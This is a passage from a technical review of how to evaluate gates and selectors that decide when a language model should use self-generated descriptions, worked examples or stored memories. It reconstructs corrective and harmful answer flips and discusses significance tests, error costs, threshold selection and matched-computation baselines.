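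Gwak and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from creating the problem, but their copying test suggests that producing relevant text just before the answer may matter more than inventing it. Copying creates nothing new, yet it recovered 3.28 of the 5.21 points between reading an example and writing one on MATH. With Llama-3.3-70B, even 50 random letters in place of the example raised accuracy on GSM8K from 32.67% to 33.82%, a little under half of the gain from writing a real one.

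The models in these tests had to answer without reasoning step by step, which is why the scores are so low. When GPT-4o-mini could reason on MATH, writing an example raised its score only from 75.36% to 76.59%, and reading one lowered it to 72.90%. The study covers only mathematics and uses older models, so the effect may be small in current models that reason by default. Developers still have a reason to test stored examples by having the model read them, because a gain measured while the model was writing an example may disappear when it reads the stored copy.

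### Comparing answers with and without a memory

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, applies the comparison to memories, with a method called Causal Memory Intervention (CMI). A search first proposes memories that may be relevant. For each one, the model answers the question with no memory, with the memory, and with a perturbed (altered) version of it. A program then scores each answer between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the correct answer. Writing $s$ for these scores, CMI calculates

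$$\text{Utility} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{none}}, \qquad \text{Stability} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{perturbed}}.$$

The method keeps a memory if its utility is above zero and its stability is at least zero. The model then gives its final answer using the memories that were kept. Utility measures a memory's benefit, which Causal-CoG's divergence does not.

Srivastava built a benchmark for this, Causal-LoCoMo, with 87 questions about long conversations. GPT-5 helped turn the relevant parts of the conversations into 89 useful memories. The benchmark also includes 348 irrelevant memories from the same conversations and 54 harmful ones, invented to be plausible but misleading. GPT-4.1 answered the questions, so none of these memories were its own text. The counts in the table were calculated from the published rates. An answer is considered successful if it scores at least 0.7.

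| Method | Average score | Successful answers | Harmful memories selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMI | 0.846 | 71 of 87 | 0 of 54 |
| Three most similar memories | 0.839 | 68 of 87 | 53 of 54 |
| Whole conversation history | 0.515 | 19 of 87 | Not applicable |
| No memory | 0.429 | 3 of 87 | 0 of 54 |

CMI answered only three more questions successfully than the similarity search, which could easily be chance. Another method, which rewrites memories as short lessons, scored 0.845. The clear difference is that the similarity search selected nearly all of the harmful memories. It still did about as well as CMI, so those memories can't have done much damage when a useful memory was also in the input.

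Also, a misleading memory could spoil at most three answers on this benchmark, because the model answered only three questions successfully without a memory. This may be why the average utility of the harmful memories was only −0.033, compared with +0.307 for the useful ones. A better test would include many questions that the model can answer without a memory.

### Correct answers inside the selection loop

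CMI compares its trial answers with the correct answer before it decides which memories to use. A system that already had the correct answer could just return it. Without the correct answer, a system could measure only how much a memory changes its answers, not whether it improves them.

CMI also uses the benchmark's labels to remove memories marked as harmful. This guarantees the zero in the table, so the zero isn't evidence that CMI can recognise a misleading memory. Srivastava acknowledges this and suggests that a deployed version would have to predict the labels.

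The scoring also favours CMI, because the program that helps select its memories supplies 70% of the final score. GPT-5, acting as a judge, supplies the rest. Even with these advantages, CMI's average was only 0.007 higher than the similarity search's. The results are best read as an optimistic estimate of what a selector could achieve if it could predict which memories help.

A developer could legitimately use correct answers to test memories on past questions, as ECI2D does with worked examples. This approach would depend on the assumption that a memory that helped before will help with the new question.

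The stability rule has a separate problem. Srivastava describes it as keeping a memory only if it "does not lose its effect under perturbation". The formula does something else, as these invented scores show:

| Case | No memory | Memory | Perturbed memory | Utility | Stability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit survives | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | Keep |
| Benefit vanishes | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Keep |
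| Perturbed version helps more | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.1 | Reject |

The rule accepts a memory whose benefit disappears completely when the memory is perturbed, and rejects one that helps in both its original and perturbed versions. It can reject a memory only when the perturbed version scores higher than the original.

The right rule depends on what the perturbation changes. If it changes only the wording, the perturbed memory should still help, so the rule should require $s_{\text{perturbed}}$ to stay above $s_{\text{none}}$. If it changes a fact, such as the date of a wedding, a good memory should lose its benefit, so a large drop is a good sign. In Srivastava's results, the useful memories had an average stability of only 0.027. Their perturbed versions therefore kept about nine tenths of the benefit, and the rule probably affected few decisions.

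### Memories that the search never retrieves

CMI tests only the memories that a search proposes. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) studies what happens to the rest. Suppose a system stores about 490 memories and gives the model the six that best match each question. A developer might measure a memory's value by deleting it and checking whether the answers get worse. But deleting a memory that ranks 23rd leaves the same six in the input, so the measured effect is exactly zero, however useful the memory would have been. A system that removes memories with no measured effect would then delete it.

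Behnam and Wang express this as a product. For a given question, the effect of having memory $m$ in the store is

$$U(m) = P(m \text{ is in the input}) \times U_R(m),$$

where $U_R(m)$ is how much the memory improves the answer when the model reads it. If the search never retrieves the memory, the first factor is zero and the product says nothing about the second. Collecting more data with the same search doesn't help, because the model still never reads the memory.

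Their method, Causal Memory Policy (CMP), sets aside some places in the input for memories drawn at random. In the main experiment, the search filled four of the six places and the random draw filled two. The model answered each question 90 times, which made 180 random draws from a pool of about 32 memories, or five or six per memory on average. The estimate of $U_R(m)$ is the average score when memory $m$ was in the input minus the average score when it wasn't.

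Suppose, with invented numbers, that the memory ranked 23rd appears in 6 of the 90 runs. The model answers correctly in 5 of those 6 runs and in 21 of the other 84, so the estimated effect is 0.83 − 0.25 = 0.58. Deleting the memory from the store would have given an estimate of zero.

One of Behnam and Wang's real cases asks which streaming service the user started using most recently. The answer is Disney+, and one relevant memory, ranked 23rd of 458, is the user's remark about a documentary they saw there during a free trial. When the researchers randomly removed memories from the store, the model read the same text in all 90 runs, so the estimated effect was 0.000 with a standard error of 0.000. A developer could easily mistake this for a very precise measurement of a useless memory. Six random appearances of the memory gave an estimate of +0.704 (standard error 0.329), which is rough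 but points clearly towards keeping it.

### How well random exposure works

Behnam and Wang tested CMP with Gemini 3.7 Flash on 30 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. Answering the questions required 113 memories in total. The search never retrieved 61 of them (54%), even when the researchers randomly removed other memories from the store.

The next measure was the probability that a required memory gets a higher estimate than one that isn't required, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Random removal from the store scored 0.54, and random exposure scored 0.66. For memories that the search nearly always retrieved, the two methods scored almost the same (0.655 and 0.658). The improvement therefore came from showing the model memories it would otherwise never have read.

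Random exposure has the opposite problem. If the search retrieves a memory every time, there are no runs without it to compare. Forcing the system to leave such memories out of some runs provided the missing comparison but raised the score only to 0.67.

The larger problem is choosing the pool. The researchers put the required memories in it themselves, along with the 20 that ranked highest and 10 picked at random. If the same number of runs drew at random from the whole store of 487 memories, nearly two thirds of the memories would never appear, and none would appear five times. Smaller pools chosen by three practical rules contained almost none of the required memories. CMP can estimate the value of a memory in the pool, but no one has yet shown how a working system would choose the pool.

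Behnam and Wang criticise CMI for needing the correct answer during selection, but their own experiments also score every run against the correct answer. CMP needs that score only after the model has answered, while CMI needs it before the final answer, so a working system using CMP could perhaps rely on a user's later correction. The experiments don't test CMP with that kind of feedback, which would be patchier than a benchmark's answers.

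The random places also take space from memories that the search ranked highly. The average F1 score was 0.197 with random exposure and 0.223 without it. A difference this small could be due to chance, but the largest losses were on questions where the search had already found the right evidence.

### From an average effect to the next question

LoCoMo, the set of conversations behind Srivastava's benchmark, has many questions about each conversation, so Behnam and Wang could compare a memory's average effect over about thirty questions with its effect on each one. The average scored 0.58 at distinguishing required memories from the others. Separate estimates for each question scored 0.78 in a version of the experiment that filled all six places at random.

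Averaging a memory's effect over all questions works poorly because most memories matter to very few questions. Of 109 required memories, 77 were required for only one of the 30 questions. If such a memory raises the score by 0.6 on that question and does nothing for the other 29, its average effect is 0.02, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

The score of 0.78 applies only to the questions used for the estimates, which the model had already answered many times. To test whether the estimates carried over to new questions, Behnam and Wang made them on half of each conversation's questions and compared them with the memories' actual effects on the other half. However they combined the estimates, the correlation with those effects was never above about 0.1. Labels showing which memories each new question required had a correlation of 0.29 with the effects, so the effects were partly predictable.

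One of these combinations gave more weight to past questions that resembled the new one. Behnam and Wang point out that a system can't use this combination to decide what to delete, because the next question hasn't arrived yet. A gate could use it, since it decides after the question arrives, but this combination predicted no better than the others.

Worked examples suit this kind of trial better than memories do. A sound method for counting pencils in boxes helps with every problem of that form, and ECI2D tests it on those problems. The remark about Disney+ can help with a question about streaming services but is irrelevant to most of the user's other questions, so its effects on them are a poor guide to whether it should be kept.

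A memory's effect also depends on what else is in the input. One question asks how many hours the user has spent gaming in total, and the answer is 140. A memory that mentions 10 hours on one game is needed for the sum, but its estimated effect was −0.256. When the model read this memory without the others, it tended to give 10 hours as the total. A gate that tests memories one at a time, as CMI does, would reject a memory like this.

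Deleting a memory is riskier than leaving it out of one answer, because the system can't test a deleted memory again. Behnam and Wang therefore delete a memory only when its estimated effect is clearly negative. With this rule, 5.2 of every 100 deleted memories were required ones when the estimates came from random exposure, compared with 10.9 when they came from random removal.

Listing the least frequently used memories was simpler and safer than using CMP's estimates. When the researchers used those estimates to list the 30 least valuable memories in each store, required memories appeared on the list at 0.68 times the rate expected by chance. When they listed the least frequently used memories instead, the rate was at most 0.11 times chance, because the search retrieved required memories about twice as often as typical ones.

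## Scoring a gate by the errors it makes

A developer who has questions with known answers can score any gate that chooses between the direct answer and the answer with self-generated text:

1. Run the model on every question with and without the text, and mark both answers right or wrong.
2. Count the corrective flips, $C$, and the harmful flips, $H$.
3. Run the gate and count the flips of each kind that it accepts, $c$ and $h$.
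4. Compare the gate with never using the text, always using it, and a perfect gate.

If $D$ direct answers are right, the numbers of correct answers are

$$\text{never} = D, \quad \text{always} = D + C - H, \quad \text{perfect} = D + C, \quad \text{gate} = D + c - h.$$

The gate makes $h$ false acceptances and $C - c$ false rejections.

### Counts reconstructed from GD-Probe

Li and Zhang give percentages rather than flip counts for GD-Probe, their paired scene and detail questions, but we can estimate the counts. Of the 425 detail questions, the reasoning-trained Qwen model answered 289 correctly without its description and about 248 (58.4%) with it. Adding the description made 20.9% of the 289 correct answers wrong, or about 60. That leaves about 229 that stayed right, so the other 19 of the 248 must be corrective flips.

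| | Right with description | Wrong with description | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 229 | 60 | 289 |
| Wrong without it | 19 | 117 | 136 |
| Total | 248 | 177 | 425 |

These counts come from rounded figures and may be off by one or two. No whole number of flips gives 20.9% of 289, because 60 gives 20.8% and 61 gives 21.1%. Another set of figures supports the net loss of 41. Accuracy rose by 5.4 points on the 105 detail questions that the description covered, a gain of about 6 answers, and fell by 14.5 points on the 320 that it didn't, a loss of about 46.

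A perfect gate would get 308 answers right, or 72.5%, compared with 68.0% for never using the description and 58.4% for always using it. So a gate that picks one of the two answers can get at most 19 more answers right than the model does without the description, a gain of 4.5 percentage points.

To reach that ceiling, a gate only has to detect when the direct answer is wrong, because using the description then can't make the result worse. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) uses a gate to choose which chains of reasoning to correct, and calculates its ceiling the same way, by replacing that gate with one that flags exactly the wrong answers. Detecting whether the description covers the question helps much less. A gate that used the description on all 105 covered questions and no others would get about 295 right, achieving only a third of the available gain.

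### Equal accuracy with different errors

Suppose one gate accepts 15 of the corrective flips and 12 of the harmful ones, while a more cautious gate accepts 3 and 0.

| | Bolder gate | Cautious gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 292 | 292 |
| False acceptances | 12 | 0 |
| False rejections | 4 | 16 |

Both gates score 68.7%, a net gain of 3 correct answers over never using the description. A perfect gate would gain 19. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal the risk of using the bolder gate, which gives 12 wrong answers to questions the model would have answered correctly by itself.

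A gate's share of the available gain can also mislead if it is reported without the scores of the fixed policies (always or never intervening). In *Route, Don't Fix*, Dong, Wang and Jin (2026) built a gate that decides when to correct a model's token scores, which is the same kind of choice as when to use added text. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 50.2% without the correction and 59.7% with the gate, which captured 55% of the gain a perfect gate would achieve. Applying the correction to every question scored higher than the gate, at 61.6%, or about 66% of that gain.

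### Testing whether chance explains the difference

McNemar's test checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would produce. Questions that are right both times or wrong both times don't enter the calculation, because they carry no information about the difference. With the small correction used in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), the statistic for the reconstructed counts is

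$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|H - C| - 1)^2}{H + C} = \frac{(|60-19|-1)^2}{79} \approx 20.3.$$

If both directions were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 20.3 or more about seven times in a million. The description almost certainly lowers this model's accuracy on questions of this kind.

The same test gives no reason to prefer either invented gate to the direct answer. The bolder gate has 15 flips in one direction and 12 in the other, which gives a statistic of 0.15. Chance would produce a difference at least that large 70% of the time. The cautious gate has only three flips, too few for the formula, but an exact calculation shows that all three would go in the same direction by chance one time in four. An example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has 8 fixes and 1 break among 20 cases. Accuracy rises by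 35 points, but the exact probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is still about 4%.

Developers often test several gates on several benchmarks, which produces some false alarms. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) counts the questions that each method fixes and breaks relative to direct answering, and makes 36 comparisons per benchmark. At the usual 5% level, about two of these would look significant by chance, so the paper applies a stricter standard to the whole set. The test also assumes that the questions are independent. This is reasonable for GD-Probe's detail questions, since each has its own photograph. But POPE has several questions about each image, and one bad description can make several answers wrong, so the test would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

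### Flips that happen without the text

Two runs can disagree even when their inputs are identical. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, then between two runs without any description, about 16 answers will go from wrong to right and another 16 from right to wrong. A perfect gate, which picks the correct answer whenever either run has it, would score about 96% even though the runs differ only by chance. A ceiling calculated from one run with the description and one without should therefore be compared with the ceiling from two runs without it.

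In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in the next. It gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18, so 4 answers must have changed from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. Li and Zhang always took the most probable token, so the GD-Probe counts don't include flips caused by random sampling.

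Meaningless text also causes flips. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of random letter strings before benchmark questions. GPT-5.4's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, fell by 2.1 points overall, but by an average of 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. The second figure excludes the fall expected from chance, which the researchers estimated from 20 runs per question without the strings.

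A model's uncertainty was modestly related to the size of these changes (a correlation of 0.21) and almost unrelated to their direction. A gate like GEASS opens when the model is unsure. Low confidence helps to find the questions on which added text can change the answer, but the gate needs other evidence that the change will be for the better.

Repeated runs make small effects easier to detect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates noise due to rerunning a model from noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging over runs reduces only the first, but that was the larger one in most of Wang's comparisons. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between two models is about 8 points with one answer per problem, and between 2 and 4 points when many answers are averaged. For a gate, the developer would replace each flip with the difference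 between the model's accuracy with the text and without it. If the model is right in 60% of runs without the text and 90% with it, the benefit on that question is 0.3.

### When one error costs more than the other

A false acceptance and a false rejection both leave the user with a wrong answer, so counting them equally is a sensible default. False acceptances may deserve more weight when people already rely on the direct answers, because they may mind losing a correct answer more than missing a correction. The kind of wrong answer can matter too. Descriptions that omit an object push the model towards saying it is absent, and a blind user who asks whether there is a step ahead is in more danger from a wrong "no" than a wrong "yes".

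Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for switching from one model to a second, more expensive one. The system should switch when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of running it. For a gate, this difference is the chance of a corrective flip, $p_C$, minus the chance of a harmful one, $p_H$. Once the model has produced both answers, the computation is already spent and only the errors matter. If a false acceptance costs $K_A$ and a false rejection costs $K_R$, the gate should use the text when

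$$p_C K_R > p_H K_A.$$

If false acceptances and false rejections are equally bad, the gate should accept the generated text when a corrective flip is more likely than a harmful one. If a false acceptance is three times as bad as a false rejection, a corrective flip has to be more than three times as likely as a harmful one.

The next table applies this to one invented gate at three thresholds, using the reconstructed flips. The strict and loose thresholds match the cautious and bolder gates above. The last three columns give the weighted total of the gate's errors, with the less serious error given a weight of 1.

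| Setting | Corrective accepted | Harmful accepted | Correct answers | Equal costs | False acceptance costs 3 | False rejection costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never use | 0 | 0 | 289 | 19 | 19 | 95 |
| Strict | 3 | 0 | 292 | 16 | **16** | 80 |
| Middle | 10 | 3 | 296 | **12** | 18 | 48 |
| Loose | 15 | 12 | 292 | 16 | 40 | **32** |
| Always use | 19 | 60 | 248 | 60 | 180 | 60 |

The best threshold differs across the three cost columns. Moving from strict to middle adds 7 corrections and 3 harmful flips, which is worthwhile if a harmful flip is less than 7/3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a missed correction. Moving from middle to loose adds 5 corrections and 9 harmful flips, which is worthwhile only if a missed correction is at least 1.8 times as bad as a harmful flip.

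### Curves over all thresholds

A curve shows how a gate performs at every threshold, so a developer can compare gates before deciding how much each kind of error matters. One common choice is the risk-coverage curve from selective classification, the study of systems that may decline to answer. It plots the error rate among the cases the system accepts ("risk") against the share of cases it accepts ("coverage"). *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) traces this curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener's work of 2010.

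This curve is a poor way to score a gate, because a gate that rejects the text still gives an answer. Suppose a gate used the description only on the 229 questions that the Qwen model answers correctly with or without it. The gate would accept the description on 54% of the questions with no errors, which would score very well on the curve, but it wouldn't correct any answers.

The curve has other known problems. If a system is wrong about the case it is most confident in, the error rate at the start of the curve is 100%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) reduces the effect of such cases by dividing the number of accepted errors by the total number of cases. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) points out that a more accurate model gets a lower curve even if its confidence scores are no better at detecting errors. A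 comparison of two gates should therefore use the same model and text.

Jitkrittum and colleagues provide a more useful plot, which shows the error rate of all the final answers against the share of questions sent to the second model. For the reconstructed counts, such a curve would start at 32.0% error when no question gets a description and end at 41.6% when every question gets one. The lowest error rate any gate could reach is 27.5%.

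They also show when confidence in the first answer is enough to produce the best possible curve, for example when the second model is equally reliable on every question. Confidence can fail when the second model is a specialist that does well on some kinds of question and badly on others. The model with a description in its input resembles a specialist because it does well on scene questions and badly on small details.

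Uplift modelling, which predicts who will respond to a treatment, uses the Qini curve for this problem. Radcliffe proposed the curve in 2007, and *Improving uplift model evaluation on RCT data* (2022) describes it. The researcher ranks people by predicted gain, then plots the total gain from treating the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. In a trial, nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without treatment. The version in *Task-specific experimental design for treatment effect estimation* (2023) therefore takes the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated people within the top group and multiplies it by that group's share of everyone.

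With a language model, the developer has both outcomes and can simply count. Let $b_i$ be +1 if the question ranked $i$ is a corrective flip, −1 if it is a harmful flip and 0 otherwise. The gain from using the text on the top $k$ questions is

$$G(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i.$$

For the reconstructed counts, every ranking ends at −41, the effect of always using the description. A random ranking gives a roughly straight line to that point. A perfect ranking rises to +19 over the first 19 questions, stays flat for the 346 on which the description makes no difference, and falls by 60 at the end. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026) interprets the curve for a home blood-pressure programme in the same way, where rising stretches contain patients who benefit and falling stretches contain patients the treatment harms.

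Researchers often compare curves by the area underneath, but a gate in use has only one threshold, so the curve's height at that threshold matters more. A gate with a larger area can be lower there. If a harmful flip matters more than a helpful one, a developer can count each harmful flip as −3, for example. The invented gate's gain at the middle setting then falls from +7 to +1, while its gain at the strict setting stays at +3.

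### Choosing the threshold on other questions

A threshold chosen on the test questions will look better than it is. Suppose ten independent gates are no better than the direct answer, and each accepts 27 flips that are equally likely to correct an answer or spoil one. Each gate would typically gain or lose about 5 answers overall, but the best of the ten would gain about 8 by luck, or 1.9 points on 425 questions. Nearby thresholds accept many of the same flips, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but the gains under discussion are often only a point or two. Li and Zhang's defaults were the best of the values they tried on their test benchmarks, and Zhao and colleagues also compared settings for Causal-CoG on benchmarks they used for its main results.

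The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of questions and report the result on another. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* divides the training data into five parts, compares models on each part after training them on the other four, and keeps a separate test set for the final evaluation. All questions about the same photograph should go into the same part, because they share a description.

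The set of questions used to choose thresholds also has to be large enough. Dong and colleagues fixed their thresholds before testing, using 15 questions without the answers. They then checked other samples of 15 and found that, for the 3-billion-parameter model, 82% would have put one measurement below its cut-off. The gate would then never have applied the correction, and the whole gain on TruthfulQA would have been lost.

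### Baselines with the same computation

A method that runs a model many times should do better than other uses of the same computation. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) gives a simple way to make this comparison. The baseline is run $K$ times, where $K$ is the new method's token count divided by the baseline's, rounded up, and the most common answer is taken.

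The result isn't predictable. Voting changed the baseline scores in that paper by no more than 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the new method still scored highest on all four benchmarks. But in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), voting beat several more complicated methods on mathematics and science questions.

Whether written reasoning improves a model's answers can depend on the token limit. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics. With a limit of about 700 tokens, the model scored 28.9% when it thought first and 51.3% when it went straight to a written solution. The limit cut off much of the thinking, so this partly tests interrupted reasoning. With around 3,500 tokens, thinking generally gave better single answers. Tests of a gate that switches thinking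 on for hard problems should therefore compare it with generating several short solutions that use the same total number of tokens.

Voting doesn't work for Causal-CoG or GEASS as published, because both read the direct answer from the model's probabilities and would get the same answer every time. The baseline needs variation, such as different wordings of the question or enlarged parts of the image. Zhao and colleagues partly do this by averaging over five system prompts. This scored a mean of 46.0% across the ten benchmarks, about the same as a single direct answer and well below Causal-CoG, but five short answers take far less computation than 40 descriptions. A larger model that uses the same computation in a single run would be a harder baseline to beat, and often a more practical one.

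### A different mix of questions

A gate's advantage also depends on which questions people ask. GD-Probe has equal numbers of scene and detail questions, but it scores each type separately, so we can calculate the advantage for any other mix. The table uses average scores across Li and Zhang's four models, on the assumption that accuracy within each type stays the same as the mix changes.

| Share of detail questions | Direct answer | Description always used | GEASS | Lead over the better fixed policy |
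|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.9 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 0.6 |
| 38% | 67.5 | 67.5 | 70.4 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 69.2 | 65.3 | 70.8 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 70.3 | 63.9 | 71.1 | 0.8 |

The gate's advantage is greatest at about 38%, where always using the description and never using it do equally well. If nearly all the questions are of one type, a developer can get most of the benefit from one of these fixed policies. A benchmark with an even mix may therefore make a gate look more valuable than it would be in a product. The developer should recalculate the advantage using the mix in real use, and recheck the threshold, because the model's confidence may be less accurate on unfamiliar questions.

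Some gates also rely on information that only a benchmark supplies. Dong and colleagues' gate never applies the correction to clinical questions, and in the main tests it identified those questions by the benchmark's name. The lack of harm on them is therefore little evidence that the gate itself can tell when to apply the correction. When the researchers replaced the names with a keyword test, the test identified 82% of the clinical questions.

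### What Causal-CoG's flip chart establishes

Zhao and colleagues published a chart of corrective and harmful flips for several sets of questions, including two parts of MMBench. It divides the questions by Causal-CoG's rule, which uses the descriptions when their effect (TIE) is greater than the image's (NDE). Most flips were corrective where the rule used the descriptions and harmful where it rejected them.

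In the notation above, the first result is $c > h$, so the gate beats never using the descriptions. The second is $H - h > C - c$, so it also beats always using them. The chart shows that the gate succeeded in beating both fixed policies on those questions, but the accuracy scores already imply this.

Neither result shows how many errors the gate made. Suppose it accepts 10 corrective flips and 5 harmful ones, and rejects 40 corrective and 60 harmful. Most accepted flips are then corrective and most rejected flips are harmful, as Zhao and colleagues describe, yet the gate has rejected 80% of the corrective flips.

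The scores on SEEDBench, the largest benchmark, are ambiguous in the same way. LLaVA's accuracy with and without each part of the method implies that corrective flips outnumbered harmful ones by about 286 where the gate used the descriptions, and that harmful flips outnumbered corrective ones by about 435 where it didn't. The first difference could come from 300 corrective and 14 harmful flips, or from 1,500 and 1,214. In the second case, the gate would have made 1,200 more correct answers wrong, with the same overall accuracy.

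The chart also leaves out the questions on which the descriptions made no difference, so it doesn't show the share of all questions that the gate accepted. And it doesn't compare Causal-CoG's rule with a simpler one, such as using the descriptions whenever the direct answer has low confidence. Both rules could be run on the same stored answers. Counting the flips each accepts would show whether comparing TIE with NDE works better than using confidence alone.
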